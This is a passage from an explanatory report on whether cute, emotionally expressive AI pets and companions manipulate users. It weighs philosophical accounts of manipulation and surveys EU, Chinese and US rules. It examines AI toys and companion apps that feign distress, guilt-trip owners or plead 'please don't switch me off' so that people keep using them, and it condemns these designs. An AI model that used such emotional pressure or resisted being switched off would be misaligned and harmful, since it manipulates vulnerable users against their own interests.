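A looser definition counts any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons as manipulation. Nearly all cute design would then be manipulative. Dressing smartly for a job interview would be too, because a good suit is little evidence of what a person is like, but few people would call that manipulation.

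A more plausible version considers how the influence affects a person's thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that make deliberation worse. A robot's cuteness worsens a buyer's deliberation if she skips the privacy settings because the robot looks harmless, but not if she feels tenderness and still compares prices and reads the settings as carefully as ever. Whether cute design manipulates people is therefore partly a question for experiments, which so far do not show that cuteness makes people careless in general.

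### Feelings that don't fit

Another view is that manipulation is a kind of trickery that gives the victim a faulty belief, desire or emotion. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares these to levers that a manipulator pushes away from their ideal settings. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant, desires match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

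In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. His sulking plays on her sympathy, so that she gives his preference more weight than she should. It doesn't give her a false belief, because she already knows which restaurant he prefers. In the same way, a robot that droops at bedtime can lead its owner to give its supposed wish for company more weight than their own need for sleep.

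On Noggle's account, whether a cue is manipulative depends on whether the resulting feeling suits the situation, not on whether the cue works before the user has time to reflect. Delight in a robot's wobble requires no false belief, just as delight in a cartoon requires none, but guilt about hurting the robot makes sense only if the robot can be hurt. A design that encourages delight is therefore much easier to defend than one that encourages guilt.

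Philosophers disagree about who sets the ideal. In Noggle's 1996 version, manipulators try to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty, so a designer who sincerely thought learners ought to feel guilty about a missed lesson would not be manipulating them. In Anne Barnhill's version, manipulation causes failings that typically go against the person's own interests, so a reproach that helps someone learn Spanish might not count, even if the guilt is misplaced.

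### Playing on a weakness

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out open pressure. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King later described a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation and place it between persuasion and coercion.

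The urge to look after small, helpless creatures is one of people's better traits, but it can also be a weakness that gives others power over them. Rudinow's definition depends on whether the influencer expects the target to find the pressure hard to resist. An influencer might expect this because people respond to cute cues quickly, or because the target is lonely. In *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023) argue that designers could exploit people's one-way bonds with robots, and that children and older people would be especially vulnerable.

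Noggle has since tried to unify trickery and pressure by arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when an owner stays up with a whimpering toy despite knowing it is time to sleep. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works like this. Gretel might give in to Hansel because she really does value a quiet evening more than Lebanese food, in which case she makes no mistake.

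### Does anyone have to intend it?

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone who intends to hide the influence. This requirement is hard to apply when companies develop products by testing, because a message that evokes pity can perform best in a test even if nobody chose it for that reason.

Michael Klenk's account, as the Stanford entry describes it, handles such products better. Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent because they want people to do something and disregard whether their method reveals any reason to do it. On this view, a company that kept a whimper because it raised daily use, without asking whether owners had any reason to stay, would be manipulating them even if it never planned to mislead anyone. The account suits commercial design, where managers may know a great deal about what works without understanding why. Investigators could also use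 it by checking whether the company ever measured anything besides use.

### Faked feelings and hidden abilities

A robot can deceive people about several things. Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of deception:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A toy might announce that a discount ends tonight when it doesn't.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a feeling or ability that the robot lacks. A whimper that suggests loneliness would be an example.
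- **Hidden state deception** conceals something the robot can do or is doing, such as recording while it appears to be asleep.

Danaher argues that robots' faked feelings, the focus of many critics of cute robots, are not best thought of as deception. The argument rests on what Danaher calls ethical behaviourism. People can't look inside one another's minds, so they judge from behaviour who is sad or in love. If a robot consistently behaved as a loving creature does, people would have the same kind of evidence for its love.

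Few current AI pets could meet that standard. Ian Bernstein, who founded the company behind the robot Misty, told Hunter (2020), in *Why Are Robots So Freaking Cute?*, that much of the robot's original behaviour was random. If Misty happened to tilt its head at the right moment, people tended to think it was reacting to them. Even a behaviourist would not count a chance tilt as evidence of affection. A toy that seemed heartbroken whenever its owner cancelled a subscription, but never at any other parting, would not be behaving consistently like a creature that misses its owner.

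Danaher regards hiding a robot's abilities as more serious than faking its feelings, and treats it as a form of betrayal. If a toy looks sleepy but is still listening, for example, its appearance matters mainly because it hides the fact that the microphone is on.

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) focus on the person who ends up with a false belief. They argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Whether a robot's faked feeling is wrong could therefore vary from home to home.

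A more recent proposal is for designers to decide how much pretence a product needs. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a draft they presented at a workshop in April 2026, sort machines into four levels:

| Level | How the design presents the machine | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | As a machine with no human features | A plain robot vacuum cleaner | Routine cleaning, delivery or rescue |
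| 1: transparent | As humanlike, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that calls itself "just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2: implicit | As having aims of its own, without correcting that impression | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | When there is a strong reason, such as learning or health |
| 3: explicit | As having feelings, desires or a lasting self | Replika, when it says it misses users | Rare emergencies, with strict prior consent |

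A single remark can move a machine from one level to another. A vacuum cleaner that said "I love to vacuum!" would go from Level 0 to Level 3, and adding that it was joking and couldn't love anything would lower it to Level 1. Babel and colleagues want users or their guardians to consent at every level, through a conversation about the machine's aims and methods rather than a clause in the terms of service.

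The levels measure what a machine pretends to be, not how strongly it pressures people. Babel and colleagues apply them to an experiment in which cleaning robots asked people to move out of the way. They place a robot that called itself "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job" at Level 2 and one that joked about wanting to party with the person afterwards at Level 3, though the appeal to pity seems more likely to make someone feel guilty. Pretended feelings can still have real effects. In another experiment they discuss, the robot Nao tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited a count by its computer vision.

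The framework fits furry robots less well. It requires a machine to seem humanlike before it can seem to have aims or feelings, but a puppy's whimper expresses distress without seeming human. Babel and colleagues reply that any movement or sound that people can read as an emotion is in that sense humanlike. By that definition almost every animal is humanlike, so treating humanlikeness as a separate step adds little to the framework.

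### The appeal of powerlessness

The cultural theorist Sianne Ngai's account of cuteness suggests that deception may not be the whole problem. In the interview *Our Aesthetic Categories* (Jasper and Ngai, 2011), she calls cuteness "a way of aestheticizing powerlessness", meaning that it makes weakness attractive. Cute things are small, soft and unthreatening, and they look even cuter when they seem injured. According to the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin (2015), a research institute that also interviewed Ngai, the more power people have over a cute thing, the cuter they find it.

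Yet the weak thing also has power over the strong person, because its helplessness seems to demand care. Ngai describes this as a power struggle. A parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby is much stronger than the baby but still does what the baby wants.

An AI pet adds a company to this relationship. The owner feels in charge, and *Human-robot dynamics*, by Boch and Thomas, cites research suggesting that animal-like behaviour makes a robot seem more accommodating to its user's wishes. But the company writes the software and can change it overnight. Lacey and Caudwell made a similar point about home robots and data. Sumner uses Ngai's idea to explain how a camera can watch a household while looking as if it needs the household's protection.

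This arrangement also affects how people judge a plea. The Stanford entry observes that manipulation is often a tactic of people with little power, and that children probably resort to it because they lack other ways to get what they want. Adults make allowances for this, and an owner may do the same for a plush toy that begs, even though the company that profits has many other ways to keep a customer, such as lowering the price or making a better toy.

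In *Robots in Popular Culture*, McIntyre extends the argument to whole industries. Film robots often have clumsy bodies, limited speech and childlike minds. McIntyre argues that the extreme softness of Baymax, the inflatable medical robot in Disney's *Big Hero 6*, helps hide the threat that real robots pose to jobs.

Ngai and McIntyre interpret culture, and neither measured how buyers feel. McIntyre mentions the psychologists Gary Sherman and Jonathan Haidt, who think cuteness invites play more often than protection. If they are right, many owners may not feel like guardians of something weak.

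Ngai also thinks the pleasure of cuteness is "easily overpowered by a second feeling of manipulation or exploitation". That reaction would give users some protection, and designers seem to be aware of it. Hunter describes a dispute over Gita, a knee-high robot that carries its owner's belongings. The roboticists wanted it to have eyes, and for six months the designers peeled googly eyes off the prototypes every morning. The designers won because the eyes were, in chief executive Greg Lynn's words, "too cloying". They left the robot's real sensors visible, partly so people could understand how it detected them, and people still found it cute.

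### The case for cute design

Most owners know that their robot is a machine and enjoy it as one. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) compares the illusions of speaking machines and computer games to stage magic. A magician's audience wants to be fooled. The Stanford entry also suggests that playing on people's emotions in drama may not be wrong at all.

This defence works well for a robot that wriggles and squeaks, but less well when the illusion leads to a request. A theatre audience knows when the show will end and what it has cost, whereas an AI pet stays in the home and may later prompt its owner to renew a subscription. Knowing that something is a machine also gives only limited protection. The students who left Nao running after it begged presumably knew it was a robot. The defence doesn't cover users who can't reliably tell that they are dealing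 with a machine, including small children and some people with dementia.

Defenders can also point out that babies, pets and cartoon characters use the same cues. But a crying baby usually needs something, so on Noggle's account the parent's concern fits the situation, and nobody designed the cry to increase revenue. Cartoons are a closer parallel, because studios do design them to sell tickets and toys. But an AI pet can respond with a plea just as its owner is about to leave, whereas a film can't target an individual viewer this way.

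Every machine has to look like something, which justifies giving it a pleasant shape but not choosing a shape to exploit people. The Stanford entry makes a similar point about nudges, which steer people's choices without restricting them. It gives the example of a packed underground train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another but aren't entitled to push a rival job candidate out of the door.

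Cute design can help the user as well as the company. Scassellati argues that it can be honest, because people expect too much of robots and a babyish look lowers their expectations, just as nobody expects a puppy to re-shelve books. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal adds that people handle an infantile robot gently and demand less of it. Scassellati has noticed that people speak to such robots more slowly and clearly, which makes their speech easier to process.

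That argument dates from 2018 and holds only if the robot's abilities are modest. A toy may now look like a helpless animal but converse like a general-purpose chatbot, so its looks understate what it can do. A babyish appearance also signals only how competent a robot is. It may correctly suggest that the robot can carry little while misleading people about how much it can record, which is what Danaher means by a hidden state.

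Another defence is that a stylised robot is less deceptive than a lifelike one. Breazeal said that Jibo, which looked like a table lamp, wasn't "trying to be human in any way". Nobody could mistake it for a person, as they might a realistic android. But a simple body can still express feelings convincingly, as a good puppet does. Joel Gn, a scholar of machine cuteness whom Sumner quotes, writes that cute design organises "perception within a nuanced social space". A stylised robot can therefore be obviously a machine and still prompt people to respond as they would to a creature with needs.

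The most persuasive defence of cute design is that it can serve people's own goals. Maja Mataric, a founder of socially assistive robotics, told Hunter that people respond naturally and positively to cuteness. Hunter writes that a cute robot in this field may make users more willing to practise eye contact or take medicine on time. The Next Web describes patients who tested robotic weight-loss coaches at home for two months. By the end they had named the robots and dressed them in hats and scarves, and they didn't want to give them back.

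A good result doesn't settle whether the method was manipulative, as the articles about calories show. Babel and colleagues suggest that a robot might be justified in telling a chemotherapy patient, "I'll be very upset if you don't" take the medicine. Except that the speaker is a robot, this is the same as the case of the disappointed doctor, which Faden and colleagues called manipulation. It could be manipulation and still be right if the patient's life depended on the drug and nothing gentler worked. If patients agreed to this kind of pressure beforehand, much of the objection would disappear. Cuteness may not be the best way to persuade patients, since Hunter mentions eldercare research suggesting that people are less receptive to suggestions from cute robots.

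### Three machines, judged by each account

The table applies the accounts to the three designs, assuming an adult user who knows that each one is a machine.

| Account | Vacuum that chirps when stuck | Mascot that looks hurt | Plush that pleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Only if the company hides its real aim | Only if the company hides its real aim |
| Worse deliberation | No | Depends on whether practice is the best use of the time | Probably |
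| Trickery | No | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Yes |
| Playing on a weakness | No | Mildly | Yes |
| Negligence | No | Depends on how the company chose the message | Yes, if the company looked only at use |
| Danaher's types | An honest signal | A faked feeling | A faked feeling |
| Babel's levels | 0, or higher if the chirp expresses distress | 3 | 3 |

The vacuum cleaner's sad chirp is not manipulative, because it accurately signals that the machine is stuck, and the owner probably wants it to finish the carpet. The chirp may bring the owner faster than a flat beep would, but it draws attention to the right problem. Only Babel's framework complicates this judgment, since it might put a sad chirp at a higher level than a beep that does the same job. The chirp would be manipulative if it accompanied an advertisement for new brushes when the old ones still worked.

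The accounts differ most on the mascot. Anyone can see that the drawing is meant to make learners practise, so for Susser and colleagues it is an open appeal. But learners assume that the company wants them to learn. If the company tuned the mascot's expression to make people open the app and see advertisements, whether or not they learned anything, its real aim would be hidden, like the alcohol industry's in the cigarette packet example. Susser and colleagues also discuss messages that Uber sent to drivers who were trying to stop work, such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" These took advantage of people's preoccupation with goals, as an app does when it warns learners that they are about to lose a long streak of daily lessons.

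On Noggle's account, the problem is that the learner feels guilty about the wrong thing. A learner who has broken a resolution may have good reason to regret it, but not to feel that they have hurt a cartoon. Barnhill might excuse the mascot if the misplaced guilt helped the learner. The Stanford entry suggests a middle position, using the example of someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates this person into staying away may be acting rightly overall, but an honest way to help would still be better. By the same reasoning, the company should send a plain reminder if it works as well as one with a hurt-looking owl.

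Most accounts of manipulation condemn the plush companion, though for different reasons. Its plea, "please don't switch me off", produces pity for something that isn't suffering, puts pressure on a caring owner, and may exist only because it increases use. The hidden-influence account is the exception, because an adult who hears the plea knows what the toy is designed to make them do. By the reasoning of the martini example, an owner who gives in has acted on a bad reason but has not been manipulated.

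This verdict depends on treating the plea as the toy's, but any purpose behind it belongs to the company. If an owner thinks the plea is part of the game when the company is using it to secure next month's payment, the owner doesn't understand the influence, and Susser and colleagues could call it manipulation. If the owner is a small child who believes the toy is frightened, the plea also deceives the child, and Susser and colleagues regard nearly all deception as manipulation.

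Almost everyone would be satisfied if the plush instead yawned and curled up when its owner switched it off. The sleepiness would be as fake as the fear, and might still be assigned a high level under Babel's framework. But a yawn is at least as cute, and it gives the owner no reason to feel guilty or to stay.

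## What limits do laws and designers set, and do they work?

No major law restricts cuteness itself. Lawmakers have instead restricted manipulation, required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and limited what companies can offer children. A good test of these rules is the plush companion that pleads when its owner switches it off, assuming it talks, remembers earlier conversations and needs a monthly subscription. As of December 2026, a company can probably sell it to adults in the European Union and the United States with the plea included, but would probably have to remove the plea in China.

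### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique meets all of these conditions:

- It materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
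- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The plush toy's plea might meet the first three conditions, because an owner who leaves the toy on out of pity has made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Harm is much harder to show. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective farewell message kept people chatting only 82 seconds longer. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, allow for harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could argue that months of pleading had damaged an owner's sleep or friendships. But the regulator would need evidence, and Kirk's month-long trial of warmer chatbots found no detectable effect on emotional health.

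Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. A toy that pleads with a small child or a person with dementia could fall under this rule. Loneliness alone probably isn't enough, since the recitals give extreme poverty and membership of a minority as examples of a social or economic situation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to take on increasingly risky challenges, which is far more dangerous than a toy that pleads with a child.

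The EU AI Act does not require proof that a company intended harm, so a company could break the law with a plea to users that it kept only because the plea performed well in tests. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 50 also requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. With a talking toy bear, it is usually obvious to an adult but might not be to a toddler. From 2030, a new EU toy safety regulation will also require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health.

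### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that could apply to the plea even without proof of significant harm. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Under the proposal, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements.

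Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A toy's plea for more time with its owner could therefore distort an economic decision even if the owner bought nothing. Companies might still argue that a switch on the toy's stomach is not part of an online interface, but that would be harder to argue about the toy's phone app.

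The proposal also takes a broader view of vulnerability than the AI Act. It covers misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, which might include a recent bereavement. Sibony and colleagues welcome this recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable.

The proposal comes with a blacklist of designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Two days before publication, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported on an earlier version. According to East Money's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese summary of the press coverage, the ten designs in the draft included:

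- making it much harder to cancel a service than to sign up;
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice;
- repeatedly asking people to change a decision they have already made;
- sending fake notifications that someone has contacted the user.

A single whimper might not count as repeated pressure, but a toy that begged each time its owner tried to turn it off probably would. The last item could cover an app that sends the message "Your pet misses you", if a plush toy counts as "someone".

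The leaked draft would also have let users turn off AI features that simulate a personal relationship to keep them engaged. The published proposal lets people disable addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal on children's online safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

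Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. This objection is especially strong for AI pets, because the owners most attached to a pet are probably the least likely to look for a setting that stops it from acting as if it misses them. The default setting therefore matters a great deal.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after they entered into force. East Money reports that the German government had already objected in October, preferring to amend the existing consumer directives.

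### China's rules on humanlike AI

China regulates emotional dependence directly. Five government agencies issued interim measures on humanlike interactive AI in April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. The measures apply at several stages of a product's life, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

Article 10 forbids companies to design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. An internal target for how attached users should become could therefore be evidence against a company. Once the service is running, Article 8 prohibits excessively catering to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. It also prohibits psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

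China's rules require companies to make clear that users are dealing with AI and to display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, when someone shows signs of excessive dependence. Companies must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone both describe the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but in the full text of the rules, it applies to everyone.

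Article 19 matters most for the plush toy. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. A toy that begged and waited for an answer would break this rule even if the plea did no harm, but one that whimpered while shutting down at normal speed would have a better defence.

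The measures are stricter for minors. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual relative or partner, and need a parent's consent to provide other humanlike services to children under 14. They must offer a mode for minors with time limits and reminders of reality, and let parents block particular characters and restrict spending. The plush could presumably still act as a child's friend or pet, but not as a mother.

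The measures cover an AI pet only if it imitates a natural person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. A plush toy that chats about its owner's day probably qualifies, but a furry robot that only squeaks, such as Moflin, may not. Later rules could cover such robots too. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), Chinese regulators are extending the same concern from chatbots to avatars and robots. China's industry ministry also says it will set standards for AI toys when the time is right, Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports.

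Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for vague definitions and for leaving unclear which companies they regulate. This could be a practical problem for a plush toy whose body, app and language model come from three different companies. They also find the test of vulnerability too simple and want it to consider a person's mental state. The measures give special protection to minors and older people, but a depressed 35-year-old belongs to neither group.

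The fines are small. When no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers. Spread over the 300,000 Fuzozo toys that companies have reportedly sold, the larger fine would come to

200,000 / 300,000 ≈ 0.67 yuan, or about 10 US cents, per toy

Other powers could have more effect. Authorities can suspend new registrations or shut a service down, and app stores must check that companies have carried out safety assessments. Companies must submit these before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessments must cover how long people use the service, which gives regulators information that researchers rarely get.

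### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

American laws on companion chatbots rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is AI. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide.

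When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours of continuous use, it must remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The final law doesn't specifically prohibit a talking toy from begging a child not to leave.

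New York's law, in force since November 2025, applies to AI companions that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and sustain personal conversations. A companion must do all three to be covered. Companies must tell users of every age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Companies must also refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

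California has also considered a four-year moratorium on the sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 18. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, proposed it in January 2026 as SB 867. It was still a proposal in August, according to Science and Technology Daily. The moratorium would block sales of toys that plead with children to stay, but it would also block sales of talking toys that let a child leave without complaint.

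The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry gathers information and does not accuse the companies of breaking the law. In the same month, the US government brought a privacy case against the robot toymaker Apitor on a referral from the FTC. It accused Apitor of allowing a third party to collect children's locations without their parents' consent, but did not accuse it of using emotional pressure.

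The table applies the rules to the talking plush toy.

| Rules | Is the plea banned? | What must the company disclose? | What stays legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if it is likely to cause significant harm | That the toy uses AI, unless this is obvious | A plea that merely delays an adult for a minute |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Possibly, especially if repeated | Subscription terms, including renewal | A cute body and a friendly goodbye |
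| China's interim measures | Yes, if it obstructs switching off | That the toy uses AI, with time reminders every two hours | Companionship for adults without dependence as a goal |
| California's SB 243 | No | That the toy uses AI, if people could be misled; always to known minors, with reminders every three hours | The plea, even to a child |
| New York's companion law | No | That the toy is not human, at the start and every three hours | The plea, even to a child |

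A company could avoid several of these rules by making a toy that acts needy without speaking. For example, a silent plush toy that trembled when its owner reached for the off switch would fall outside the California and New York laws, and perhaps outside China's. The EU rules do not depend on speech, so they are better suited to furry robots.

### Do reminders help?

Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced chatbot safety bills in the past two years, and that most of these bills rely on disclosure. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that lawmakers who rely on disclosure misunderstand the problem. Luria finds in ongoing research that almost all users know they are talking to AI, but that knowing this "doesn't change how our brain works in response".

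Reminding users that a companion is software can correct a false belief, but it is unlikely to do much about feelings that don't depend on that belief. Replika users, for example, knew that the companions they mourned were software.

Reminders might even do harm. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that reminders could distress isolated people by repeatedly telling them that their one source of support is not a person. Some people also confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so can't judge them. Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2021), in *Nudging online privacy behaviour with anthropomorphic cues*, cite an experiment in which people were more willing to disclose health information to an automated virtual human than to one that a person controlled. Reminding people that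 a chatbot isn't human might therefore encourage them to disclose more.

These are reasons to test reminders, but they don't prove that reminders backfire. A trial could randomly assign lonely users to see a reminder every session, every three hours or never, and measure their mood, time spent using the AI and contact with other people. The wording and placement would probably matter too. "You are talking to AI" might feel like a rebuff in the middle of a confession but cause no distress on a settings page. Small children and people with dementia may benefit more from an explanation because they are less certain what the machine is, though a pop-up is unlikely to be the best way to give it.

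### An on-screen character that failed to make people careful

Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues, who worked for the European Commission's research centre, tested a different kind of warning. They thought a human face on a website might make people feel watched and so disclose less about themselves. Their 1,217 participants, in Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, believed they were evaluating a new search engine.

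After four general-knowledge questions, participants saw three sets of three questions and chose one from each set to look up. Two questions in each set were harmless, such as which Shakespeare play was first performed in 1604. The third revealed something personal by asking, depending on the set, for a celebrity born in the same year as the participant, the founding year of the participant's bank, or the address of a favourite restaurant in their home town. The researchers counted anyone who chose at least one of the personal questions as having disclosed personal information.

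People were randomly assigned to an ordinary search page, one with a picture of a woman who looked like a customer service agent, or one on which the same woman moved her head and followed the cursor with her eyes.

| Search page | Number of people | Share who disclosed something |
|---|---|---|
| No character | 419 | 50% |
| Still character | 415 | 59% |
| Moving character | 383 | 57% |

Neither character made people more careful about what they disclosed. The still one seems to have led them to disclose more, but the effect was small and disappeared when the researchers counted how many personal questions each person had answered. The increase with the moving character was not statistically significant. Participants felt slightly more observed by the moving woman than by the still one (3.53 versus 3.26 on a seven-point scale), but they did not disclose detectably less.

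Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues suggest that a face can make people feel trusting as well as watched, and that the two effects may have cancelled each other out when the character moved. They did not measure trust, so this is a guess. Both pages with a character also linked to a privacy policy, which may have reassured people.

The measure of disclosure is also rather crude. Someone who chose questions at random would pick at least one personal question with a probability of

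1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

Even the people who saw the still character stayed below that figure. They may have been protecting their privacy or just found the other questions easier. The woman was humanlike but not cute, so the experiment does not show what effect a cute character, such as a kitten, would have had. It does show that regulators cannot assume a friendly character will make people cautious, even if its designers intend it as a warning. People with less education disclosed more, so a measure that relies on users noticing a subtle cue may protect them least.

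### Break prompts and time limits

Reminders to take a break often come too late to affect ordinary use. California's reminder comes after three hours and China's after two. In the trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people used ChatGPT for an average of about five or six minutes a day, so they would hardly ever have seen either one. Someone who talks to a companion for twenty minutes every night instead of calling a friend would never see one. The rules target long sessions, which may be the riskiest, but dependence can also develop through short, frequent ones.

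Gambling research offers some evidence on whether prompts work when they appear. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (2015), Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two messages shown after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. A simple message led 0.67% of gamblers to stop playing. A message that also told them how few people played that long, and addressed common mistakes in their thinking, led 1.39% to stop. The more detailed message about doubled the share who stopped, but more than 98% of people still kept playing.

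A companion that responds to a break reminder with disappointment could weaken the reminder further. If a pop-up suggests a break and the plush toy then asks its owner to stay, the company has followed a rule but undermined its purpose. Regulators would need to look at both messages together.

Hard time limits leave users less choice, but they are not necessarily more effective. In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common afterwards. They could not separate children's accounts from adults', so the totals may hide a reduction among children. Some children may also have played on a parent's account.

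A limit on a plush toy could be easier to enforce than one on a phone game, because a family often has only one such toy and a parent can see it. But a limit can also serve the company, as when a toy stops talking until a parent pays.

### What designers can do instead

The simplest alternative is a neutral goodbye. A regulator could test a toy as De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps, by saying goodbye to it hundreds of times. If it found no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about

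3 / 200 = 1.5%

which is a much clearer standard than asking whether the toy "induces dependence". Companies have little commercial reason to adopt neutral goodbyes unprompted, since some manipulative farewells hold users without driving them away. This is a good argument for a rule like China's on leaving a service.

Designers can also make a machine friendly without having it simulate suffering. A robot can look pleased when its owner returns without having looked miserable while they were away. It still needs to signal problems such as a low battery or a jammed wheel. A sensible rule would be that the machine expresses a need only when it has one, and stops once the owner has dealt with it or decided not to.

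How cute a machine should be depends on its job. A company probably gains little by giving a banking assistant puppy eyes, but a cute appearance may be more useful on a robot that encourages a child to practise reading. If the machine has a camera, a visible light or a shutter would help visitors notice it despite the machine's harmless look.

Settings can help when one person in a home enjoys a robot that follows them around and complains, but another finds it oppressive. Designers could offer a quiet mode and separate controls for sounds, notifications and displays of need. They should make the gentler version the default, because a lonely owner who lowers a robot pet's affection setting might feel rejected by someone they love, even though they chose the change themselves.

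Few companies seem to plan for the end of a product. China's measures require advance notice when a humanlike service closes, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible, but they don't require a toy to keep working. A better plan would let owners save the toy's memories and keep its basic functions running without the company's servers. After the maker of the robot Moxie ran into financial trouble, it released OpenMoxie, software that let owners run the robot through their own computers. This required some technical skill, so it would have helped more families if the company had built it in from the start.

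### What AI laboratories test for

Companies that build the underlying language models have begun to test for emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It defines the problem as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to this report's definition of emotional dependence.

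OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people

OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model gave the desired response in 97% of a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. The claimed improvement is large, but OpenAI was assessing its own product and decided what counted as a good response. The test also measures what the model writes, not whether users become less dependent over the following months.

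In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that it should support people who rely on it emotionally while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. This describes the company's aim and doesn't show whether Claude meets it.

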